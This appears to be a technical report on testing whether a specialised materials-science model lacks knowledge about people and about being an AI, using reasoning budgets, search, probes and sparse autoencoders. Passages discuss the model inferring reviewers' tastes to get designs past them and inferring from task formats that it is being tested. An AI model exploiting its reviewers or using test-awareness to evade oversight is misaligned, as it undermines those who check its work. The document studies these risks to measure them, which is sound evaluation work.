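The laboratory would be safer assuming that the model can combine any facts it is known to have. It can then list those facts and have a program follow the chains between them. If a chain leads to something the model doesn't know according to the restriction claim, such as how to keep a report from being sent back, the laboratory should count it as known even if the model has failed every question about it. This method covers only the facts the laboratory has found, but for those facts it doesn't depend on how the model performs in a test.

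## Testing with long reasoning, tools and search

Most deployed systems don't have to answer immediately. They may reason for hours, run programs, search the web and read whatever their users attach. A test that requires an immediate answer from the model alone is weak evidence of what such a system can work out.

A model can produce stored knowledge with little or no working, but it has to work out rebuilt knowledge from other things available to it. Few people remember what 17 × 24 is, but most can work out 408 with a pencil. An examiner who gave them only two seconds would conclude that they didn't know it. The distinction matters less to someone relying on a restriction claim than it might seem, because a model that works out a reviewer's tastes on the spot can exploit them just as effectively as one that learned them in training.

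A system can rebuild knowledge by deriving it from principles it knows, finding it with a search tool, or taking it from the prompt.

### Deriving the answer, and what each attempt costs

Open problems in mathematics give the clearest evidence of derivation, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

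Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the tests, then made further attempts with the same version of Astra. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once across all attempts. Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The two counts are not a controlled comparison. In the further attempts, Epoch raised the budgets, varied the software around the model and tried some problems more often than others, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. But Astra's four successful attempts at the three additional problems cost $363, $405, $617 and $1,384, so all four would have counted as failures under the $300 limit.

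Spending more did not help with most of the problems. Epoch tried most of the others between two and five times without solving any. But by 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. So within about two months, someone had solved a dozen problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's tests.

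The required form of the answer may also have caused some of the failures. An earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. A model could have the right idea for a proof and still run out of money while writing it in Lean.

A model's ability can go unnoticed because nobody has asked it the right question. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays a report that two publicly available models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people who asked them already knew that an AI had solved the problem, and the models may have been able to look up discussion of it. Even so, anyone who had judged these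 models by their earlier proofs would probably have underestimated them.

A tester should therefore report how much effort went into a failed attempt. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends figures such as the success rate per dollar, but dollars are a rough measure of effort. In that paper's own experiment, an AI agent built a phone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Building the app cost $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review.

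Mathematics is also unusually well suited to derivation, because the answer follows from premises the model already has. For most facts about people, the model needs some evidence to reason from. A model with no evidence about people could think indefinitely without finding out whether referees like short reports.

### Finding the answer with a search tool

A model with web search can get that evidence in seconds. Search can also make an answer the model looked up appear to be one it derived. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that in October 2025, OpenAI's then vice president of science claimed GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems and later chose the 68 for Epoch, objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. He had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

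GPT-5 was still useful, since it found solutions that a specialist had missed. For a restriction claim, though, what the developer can do next depends on where the model gets its information. If the materials model learns about reviewers by searching, the laboratory can remove the search tool, but that will not help if the model works the same things out from its own knowledge. The laboratory can find out which is happening by asking the same questions with search on and off.

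Live search makes such a test hard to repeat because the web changes. *Open-World Evaluations* notes that an agent tested a year later has more information available, so the two results are not comparable. To avoid this, Epoch disconnected its models from the internet and gave them a fixed library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The models could look up known methods but could not find a recently published solution. The laboratory could build a similar library for materials science, but the results would apply only to a system that used that library.

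### Being handed the knowledge in the prompt

A model can learn something new from its prompt even without a search tool. The filtered biology models described earlier could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this limits what any method of removing knowledge can achieve. They count everything available to the model as knowledge, including what is in its weights, its prompt and any documents it can retrieve.

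Their example is a model that describes animals using six basic features. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, and it still has the concept of a cat. A user can therefore write that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove features that the model needs for permitted subjects.

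Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If *M* is the original model, *M̂* the model after unlearning and *X̂* the forbidden material, the claim is that for some prompt

*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

With the right prompt, the altered model responds to the forbidden material much as the original did. This argument applies even to exact unlearning, the most complete removal possible, which leaves a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the removed data. For example, a model that never learned about tigers can still understand a definition of a tiger.

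The paper contains no experiment, and its example, a tiger, can be defined in one sentence. Explaining a whole branch of psychology might take hundreds of pages, which the model would have to understand well enough to use. The model must also get the definition from somewhere. If a criminal has to explain a recipe's missing step to the model, the criminal already knows that step, so removing it still makes the model less useful to people who don't.

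That defence is much weaker for the materials model, because people can teach it things without meaning to. An engineer who attaches last year's correspondence with reviewers as background also gives the model evidence about what those reviewers like. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect such filters to be imperfect too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

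### Can a model trained on old text work out later physics?

Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, let researchers test how far a model can get beyond what it has read. Simon Willison's weblog describes the research questions behind one such model, talkie-1930, which was trained on text published before 1931. One question, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The project also tests whether vintage models can write programs when given examples in the prompt.

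Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is an attempt at the physics question. It has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of old text. Hla trained it further on physics texts and example conversations, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* (2026) lists the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay. Given evidence of one of these, the model has to explain why the physics it was trained on fails.

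This version scored 0.58 on a set of such problems, and a later version did better. The card gives no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much that training added. The reported score is also the highest from any point in training, which tends to slightly overstate how well the model would do on new problems.

The prompts gave the model a great deal of help. A physicist in 1900 had thousands of observations to consider and did not know which would overturn existing theory. GPT-1900's prompts gave it one that did. The task also asked why the old physics fails, which presupposes that it does, although physicists at the time had good reason to think it might not. Explaining why a theory fails also falls far short of finding its replacement. The test therefore measures how well a model reasons from evidence someone has chosen for it, and a good score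 would not show that it could have made the discovery unaided.

A correct answer might also come from memory. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the card for another version, says that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and that Hla trained a separate line of models to avoid this. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the card for the model that the physics versions build on, mentions physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck presented his explanation of the radiation from hot objects in December 1900, so texts from the next four years could have contained it. Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect appeared in 1905, so a correct answer to that problem is less likely to come from memory.

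Reinforcement learning may also have introduced modern ideas. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Language Model from 1913* that this can happen when a modern AI model judges a vintage model's answers. A judge that knows quantum physics can reward each small step towards it, and the vintage model then learns to move towards ideas it has never read about.

Failures by GPT-1900 would prove little either, because it is a weak model. Luo and colleagues gave its base version two sets of school science questions. It got 36.7% of the easier ones right and 23.9% of the harder ones, which is about what guessing would give on the harder set's four-option questions. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, scored 77.4% and 51.6%. Some of the gap may come from the modern wording of the questions. GPT-1900 can also handle only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words for the problem and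 all its reasoning. A larger model with more room to reason might derive relativity even if GPT-1900 can't.

### How much can a few observations reveal?

People have long disputed how little evidence a very capable reasoner would need, and no experiment has settled the question. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that makes an argument, people much cleverer than us notice the stars changing brightness in a pattern. According to a later summary, the essay's main point is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently by absolute standards. The essay argues that a large team studying an interstellar transmission bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

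Yudkowsky goes further in the most disputed passage. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple and would be actively considering it as a hypothesis, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the passage is "wrong, or at least misleading". The main difficulty is that the same frames fit many different worlds. Suppose the apple is at heights of 2.00, 1.95 and 1.80 metres in three frames taken a tenth of a second apart. Its acceleration is then

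(1.80 − 2 × 1.95 + 2.00) / 0.1² = −10 metres per second squared

which is close to the true value for gravity on Earth. But any three heights would have given some acceleration, so three frames can't even show that the acceleration is constant. They also fit a world where gravity works differently at larger distances, and a computer animation with no gravity at all. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton and Einstein for the apple differ by something like one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect.

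Defenders of the passage answer that a frame shows much more than the height of an apple, including light, shadow and the way grass bends, and that the basic laws of physics could fit in a computer program much shorter than the image file. A reasoner that tried every short program would reach those laws early. However, it would also have to infer the camera, the planet and the fruit to connect the laws to the image, and describing these may take more information than describing the laws. Trying every short program would also take far more computing than any real system has.

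The two sides are partly answering different questions. Listing a hypothesis as a possibility takes much less evidence than identifying it as the right one, and Yudkowsky claimed only the former. The objection that many worlds fit the data is strong against a reasoner that has seen only three frames, but a deployed model has usually read a large amount of text and continues to receive more.

The materials model may need little further evidence. Suppose it assigns equal probability to 1,000 accounts of what a reviewer likes. One approval or rejection carries at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half of them. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten well-chosen designs could in principle be enough to find the right account, and a busy reviewer might judge that many in a week. In practice it would take more, because reviewers are inconsistent and the model can't choose every design for how much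 it would learn from the verdict.

### What the materials model could infer from its own documents

The materials model's documents contain far more information about people than three frames of an apple contain about gravity. For example, the inch and the foot are about the size of body parts, and counting in tens is consistent with having ten fingers. A model that knew nothing else about people could not be sure of either inference, because many other histories could have produced the same units and counting system.

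A model can infer more from laboratory safety rules. A limit on exposure to a solvent over an eight-hour shift suggests that the workers breathe and go home. Rules about goggles suggest that they have eyes that are easy to damage. An instruction never to work alone, or to have a second person check a valve, suggests that people make mistakes and that others can catch them. If the manual repeats a warning three times, somebody probably ignored it. Inferences like this last one could help a model get a design past a reviewer.

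The wording of tasks gives a model evidence about who reads its answers and how it is being used. "Give your answer in under 200 words" suggests a reader with little time. "Return only a number" suggests that a program will read the answer. If thousands of unrelated tasks arrive in the same format, and many ask for values found in any handbook, such as the melting point of copper, the person asking can't need the answers. A model might infer that someone is testing it, and then that it is the kind of thing people test. Even if no document in its training data mentioned AI, this would undermine the other half of the laboratory's claim, that the model knows nothing about being a trained AI.

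Whether the model draws such inferences is something the laboratory can measure. It could write 1,000 four-option questions about the people who use its equipment and put them to both the materials model and the comparison model under three conditions. These are invented results:

| Condition | Materials model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 27% | 26% |
| Long reasoning | 41% | 40% |
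| Long reasoning with the safety manual in the prompt | 68% | 67% |

The two models differ by one point in each row, which is well within chance. The materials model therefore seems to have stored nothing useful about these people that the comparison model lacks. But either model can work out a good deal when it has time to think, and more when it has the manual. These results are consistent with the claim that the materials model's training data gave it no advantage in predicting people, but they contradict the claim that the deployed system knows nothing about people. A tester who had asked only for immediate answers would have missed that contradiction.

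### What the claim must specify, and who can make it

A restriction claim about a deployed system has to state how long the model may work, what tools it has and what it may read. For the materials model, the claim might be: "With up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per question, a Python interpreter, no network connection and no documents about people or safety, the model answers at most 45% of these 1,000 questions correctly, and does no better than the comparison model."

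The time limit in testing should be at least as long as the one in deployment. If the model can keep notes from one task to the next, a limit per question understates how long it can work on the same problem. The laboratory should also test several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, the laboratory has not found the model's maximum score and should limit its claim to the budgets it tested.

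The laboratory may not know what tools and documents its customers will add, and these can matter a lot. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a model with 1.2 billion weights to look for nine flaws they had planted in a small program. With conventional software tools and hand-built components around the model, the system found all nine. Without the hand-built components, the model could not trigger any of the flaws, though it did point to the right line of code for two. Nearly all of the ability therefore came from the components around the model. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the full system against these nine flaws, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would do on other programs.

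The same thing happens with much stronger models. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model's success rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the software around it. They conclude that a capability belongs to the model, the surrounding software and the test procedure together, and that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

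They argue that whoever assembles a system should have to assess the whole of it, because the assembler controls what goes into it and can foresee the effects. They are writing about cyberattacks and European law, which assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers of AI systems. In their view, none of these roles clearly covers someone who builds software around another company's model. Guidance from the European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Adding a search tool uses none, so it falls below that threshold.

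Suppose an engineering firm buys the materials model and connects it to ten years of archived emails with reviewers. The laboratory has never seen the archive, so it can't predict what the model will learn from it. The firm can test the combined system, but it lacks a comparison model and the test questions. The laboratory should supply both, along with a list of the conditions it tested. The firm can then make its own claim about the system, but it has to repeat the test whenever it adds a tool or another source of documents.

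## Reading a model's internal activity

Most of the tests so far depend on what the model writes. A laboratory that has the weights can also look for the knowledge in the model's internal activity, which sometimes reveals facts that a thousand samples would miss. But this search can fail too, and how strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks the knowledge depends on how the laboratory searched.

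### How a probe works

Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether the materials model keeps track of who will read a report. It could train a probe in four steps:

1. It collects 2,000 reports, half written for academic referees and half for machine operators, and labels each one.
2. It runs each report through the model and records the activity at one place, such as layer 15 at the last token. This gives a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, *h*.
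3. It trains a classifier on 1,600 of these lists. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.
4. It tests the probe on the other 400 reports.

The linear probe's formula is

P(referee) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, and leaves the model as it was.

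If the probe labels 90% of the new reports correctly, the activity at that place contains information that separates the two kinds of report, though the model may not use it. If the probe gets 50%, it failed to separate them using a weighted sum of the numbers at that layer and token, trained on those labels and that many examples. Changing any of these might give a different result.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer it reads. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model to detect whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at most 0.60 in the first few layers and about 0.95 from layer 16 onwards. A tester who probed only layer 4 would have found little sign that the model had this information.

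### A true answer that the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models hold more facts than they express. To compare the two fairly, they needed a definition of knowledge that works for both a model's outputs and its internal activity. They take a question *q*, list plausible answers, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. A scoring method *S* gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

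*K* = (1/|Ω|) Σ **1**[*S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *ã*)]

Here Ω is the set of pairs, *a* is the correct answer in a pair and *ã* is the incorrect one. The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording.

One of their questions asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

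| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model gives "Volvo" a higher probability of being written than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" a higher probability than none of them, so *K* is 3/8 by this measure. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its *K* is 8/8.

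The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) and about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who made a product, who wrote a book, and which label a musician recorded for. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the true one if it was missing. They then compared a linear probe with three scoring methods that use only the model's outputs. Two used the probability that the model would write the answer. For the third, the researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of a yes. The third method was always the best of the three, so the models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

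The probe did better still, for every model and question type. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where no other wording of the right answer had appeared either and the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%. By the rule used earlier for repeated failures, 1,000 failed samples suggest that the model gives the answer at most 0.3% of the time, but such a model can still favour the right answer when the answer is presented to it.

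Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models, because of the cost. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that large models also have trouble recalling what they store. It estimates that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts it tested, but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. With time to reason, they still fail on 11–12%.

Some of these failures may be detectable without access to the model's internals. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that supplies only the first token of the answer and checks whether the model can finish it. As a control, the test also supplies first tokens of wrong answers to which the model assigns equal probability.

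### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions to keep the probe from learning the facts during its own training. They trained it on 2,000 questions that did not appear in the test, and removed overlaps such as a person who was the subject of a training question about marriage and the answer to a test question. A linear probe also has only one weight for each number in its input, and its training data did not include the maker of the B58. Any information specific to that bus must therefore have come from the model.

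The probe could still learn general signs that an answer is correct. The researchers trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn which answer is right and not merely whether the model knows the subject. Each correct example was the model's own answer. To get each incorrect example, they sampled answers to the same question with more randomness until the model gave a wrong one.

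One remaining weakness is that the probe could have learned partly to favour tidy names. The correct training examples matched the dataset's wording exactly, and so did the true answers that the researchers added when the model had not produced them. Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem when small models wrote conclusions to logical arguments. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted which conclusions were correct at least as well as probes did. The effect is likely to be smaller in *Inside-Out*, because most of its wrong answers were probably complete names, whereas the small models often failed by writing fragments.

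Villuri and colleagues also question how often testers need a probe. Their smallest model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed. The correct answer to half of them was "no", so its accuracy was 50%. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.964, but the gap between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" scored 0.887 without a probe. This gap tended to be larger when "yes" was correct, but it always favoured "yes", so the model's answer never changed. Correcting this bias with a single number raised accuracy to 81%, about as much as adding four worked examples to the prompt. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was only 0.008.

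They conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. A constant bias in the scores can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because raising the scores of all the answers to a question equally doesn't change their order, and *K* depends only on the order. The tasks also differ, since the logic questions supplied the premises and the questions in *Inside-Out* required the model to recall a fact. The laboratory should still check the output probabilities before it trains a probe, because that takes far less work and may find the same knowledge.

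A probe may also pick up features of the question that have little to do with the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activity while it processed the question. Probes that used a different model's activity usually predicted the first model's correctness about as well. The models mostly got the same questions right, so a probe could do well by recognising hard questions. Among questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes that used the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics.

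The laboratory needs a similar check for its probe about readers, because reports for operators probably use different words from reports for referees. If the probe scores 78% on the materials model and 77% on the comparison model, it is probably detecting that difference in wording.

### Information that only some readers can use

An intercepted message in code may contain an enemy's whole plan, but someone without the key learns nothing from it. In ordinary information theory, the message is still fully informative because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it.

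Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a particular set of readers, *V*. The usable information that *X* gives about *Y* is

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) measures how uncertain the best reader in *V* is about *Y* without seeing *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) measures how uncertain the best reader is after seeing it. Uncertainty here is the average surprise at the true outcome, where the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits if the reader gave that outcome probability *p*.

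Suppose *Y* is whether the enemy will attack tomorrow, and both outcomes are equally likely. Before seeing the message, the best prediction gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Without the key, the uncertainty is still 1 bit after seeing the message, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. With the key, the uncertainty falls to 0, so the same message provides 1 bit of usable information. A codebreaker who predicted the outcome with 90% confidence, and was right 90% of the time, would have an uncertainty of about 0.47 bits and so get about 0.53 bits from the message.

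Decoding the message therefore creates usable information, although in ordinary information theory no processing can add information to a message. Processing inside a network can also make information usable. In the logic experiment, the prompt contained the premises and the conclusion from the start, but a weighted sum of the network's activations could show whether the conclusion followed from the premises only after some processing in the middle layers.

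When the laboratory uses a linear probe, *V* contains only weighted sums. If the probe finds nothing, the usable information for weighted sums is about zero. But the activity at layer 15 also goes to the model's later layers, which can compute much more than weighted sums, so they may be able to use information that the probe can't.

The result also depends on the number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. For typical sets of readers, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. The bound is larger for more complex readers, so a complicated probe that fails after training on 200 reports may have needed more examples.

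### Knowledge that a probe can miss

A probe reads a model's activity, which depends on the prompt, but most of what the model knows stays in its weights until the model uses it. The materials model might know that the Hamburg office rejects long reports, but no probe will find this in its activity while it calculates the strength of a beam.

Even with a suitable prompt, the information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Suppose the model records who a report is for in two numbers, each either +1 or −1. When the numbers are equal, the reader is a referee, and when they differ, the reader is an operator. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe trained on the two numbers will give every report a 50% chance of being for a referee. Multiplying the numbers would give the right answer every time. This example is artificial, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*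 (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found real models storing some concepts nonlinearly.

The two numbers might also be in different places, such as at two tokens far apart in the report. A probe of any type would then fail if it read only one of those tokens. A 500-token report in a 28-layer model has 14,000 places to read and about 98 million pairs of places.

Some information appears in a model's internal activity only in certain contexts. In one part of their experiment, Villuri and colleagues made false conclusions by swapping the roles in a true sentence, so that both versions contained the same words. The probe scored 0.915 at separating true conclusions from false ones when the prompt included the premises, but 0.592 when it didn't. The materials model might represent a reviewer's tastes only when the prompt mentions a review.

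A model may also compute something only when it needs it. In the earlier experiment, for example, a Claude model represented the length of a line as a number only after someone asked for it. In other cases, the model may need to write out its steps. Villuri and colleagues gave their small model directions such as "move 3 units left" and asked whether a stated final position was right. A probe scored 0.704 with two or three moves, but only 0.581 with four to six, not much better than guessing. They think the longer paths were too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps. They report no test with written steps on this task, but on the logic questions, written reasoning raised the same model's accuracy from 50% to 90%. A probe applied before the reasoning starts would miss anything the reasoning produces.

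The laboratory also cannot train a probe for a concept that nobody has thought of, because it would have no labels. Researchers have extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero that were unknown until then. A probe may give the same reading for two internal states that differ in an important way, and this problem is more serious when a system is more capable than its testers.

### The trouble with stronger readers

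The laboratory could replace the linear probe with a small neural network, which can learn rules such as multiplying two numbers. But a stronger probe may also learn to do the task itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on the activity of ELMo, an early language model, to sort words into 45 grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. They also made a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowing grammar does not help with this task, so the probe has to memorise the categories. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks the probe's selectivity.

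| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task. But the large network was nearly as accurate at memorising random categories, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo had learned the grammar. Shrinking the network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 made it much worse at memorising but hardly affected its accuracy on the real task.

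Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for a score on random labels. The model's activity may identify each word so clearly that the probe can easily memorise a label for it.

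The best control depends on what shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activity from different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could have done well by detecting how far the reasoning had got, so the researchers trained control probes with labels shuffled among states from the same point. All 50 main probes beat the controls.

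Sutter and colleagues show that a very strong reader can appear to find an algorithm in a network that has learned nothing. They studied a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers first learn a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable through the map and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. One task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, language models with random weights passed the check 100% of the time, although they could not do the task.

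Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any algorithm to any network that performs the same task. The proof does not show that anyone could learn this map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, though the experiments did test the maps on examples held out of training. The theorem is about these maps, not probes, but they point out that researchers who study probes face the same dilemma. Allowing only linear probes risks missing information the network contains, but allowing any kind of probe risks finding information that isn't there.

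A strong probe's success is ambiguous evidence about a restriction claim, because the probe may have learned the task itself. If it fails despite having enough examples, that is better evidence of absence than a linear probe's failure, because a strong probe can detect more ways of encoding information. The laboratory should therefore train both kinds of probe on the materials model and on the comparison model. If the strong probe predicts reviewers' verdicts with 61% accuracy from either model's activity, that supports the restriction claim. If it reaches 95% on both, it may have learned so much of the task itself that it hides a real difference between the models.

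### Searching without labels

With some methods, researchers look for the concepts a model uses without naming them first. The most widely studied of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large collection of directions in the model's activity and is trained to rebuild each list of numbers by adding up a few of those directions. Researchers then look at the texts in which each direction is active and try to work out what it represents. They hope the directions match the concepts the model uses.

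To measure how many such concepts the method finds, researchers need data for which they know the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activity by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a planted set of 3,200. As in real models, some directions appeared often and others very rarely. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the planted directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were the most common ones. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, so the usual measure of success did not show how much they had missed.

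Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had important parts fixed at or near random values, using activity from real language models. The restricted versions did almost as well on standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 on how easily people or programs could interpret the directions, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. A collection of directions may therefore look meaningful even if it isn't the one the model uses.

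Other tests with planted directions also found low recovery. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 attempts to recover 256 planted directions, which together made 0.42% of the possible matches. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 directions, many of them related as "dog" is to "animal". No type of autoencoder they tested performed perfectly. They gave the autoencoders room for only 4,096 directions, because autoencoders used on real models probably also have room for fewer directions than the model contains. Even if each of the 4,096 had matched a different planted direction, three-quarters of the planted directions would have been missed.

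All three studies measured recovery on artificial data built so that each concept was a direction. The share of concepts that these methods find in a real language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as the easy case, because a method that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to do better when some may not be.

Missing rare directions is a particular problem with the materials model. Its training data is mostly about crystals and alloys, so anything it learned about people would probably be active only occasionally. If the laboratory searched thousands of directions and found none about referees, that would be weak evidence that the model knows nothing about them. To measure how much the search misses, the laboratory could teach a copy of the model some facts about invented people, run the same search, and count how many of those facts the search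 finds.

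## Calculating how much repeated failures prove

Suppose the laboratory has tried prompts, fine-tuning, joined questions and probes, and none has found any knowledge of psychology in the materials model. How strongly these failures support the restriction claim depends on how often the tests would have found that knowledge if the model had it.

### What a run of failures says about the success rate

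The simplest calculation needs only the number of attempts. The laboratory draws 300 psychology questions at random from a large stock, and the model answers none correctly. Its success rate on the whole stock may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A high rate would make such a run very unlikely, so the laboratory can rule high rates out. By convention it rules out any rate that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

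(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 300 failures therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the success rate. The same rule gave the limits of 3/128 and 3/10,000 in earlier sections. The exact formula gives a limit of 1% after 299 failures.

This calculation assumes that the marking catches every correct answer. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012), a guide for vets, adjusts the formula for imperfect tests by multiplying *p* by the share of true cases that the test detects. If the laboratory's marking program marks only 60% of correct answers as correct, the laboratory needs 498 failures to support the same 1% limit.

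The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those tested. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a 60% score on a standard set of questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set, but that real tasks don't come from the set. If the laboratory's stock of prompts is entirely in English, 300 failures put no limit on what the model can do in Portuguese. Wu and colleagues studied the harder problem of certifying a model across several sources of tests at once, and found that the number of samples needed depends on how much the sources differ.

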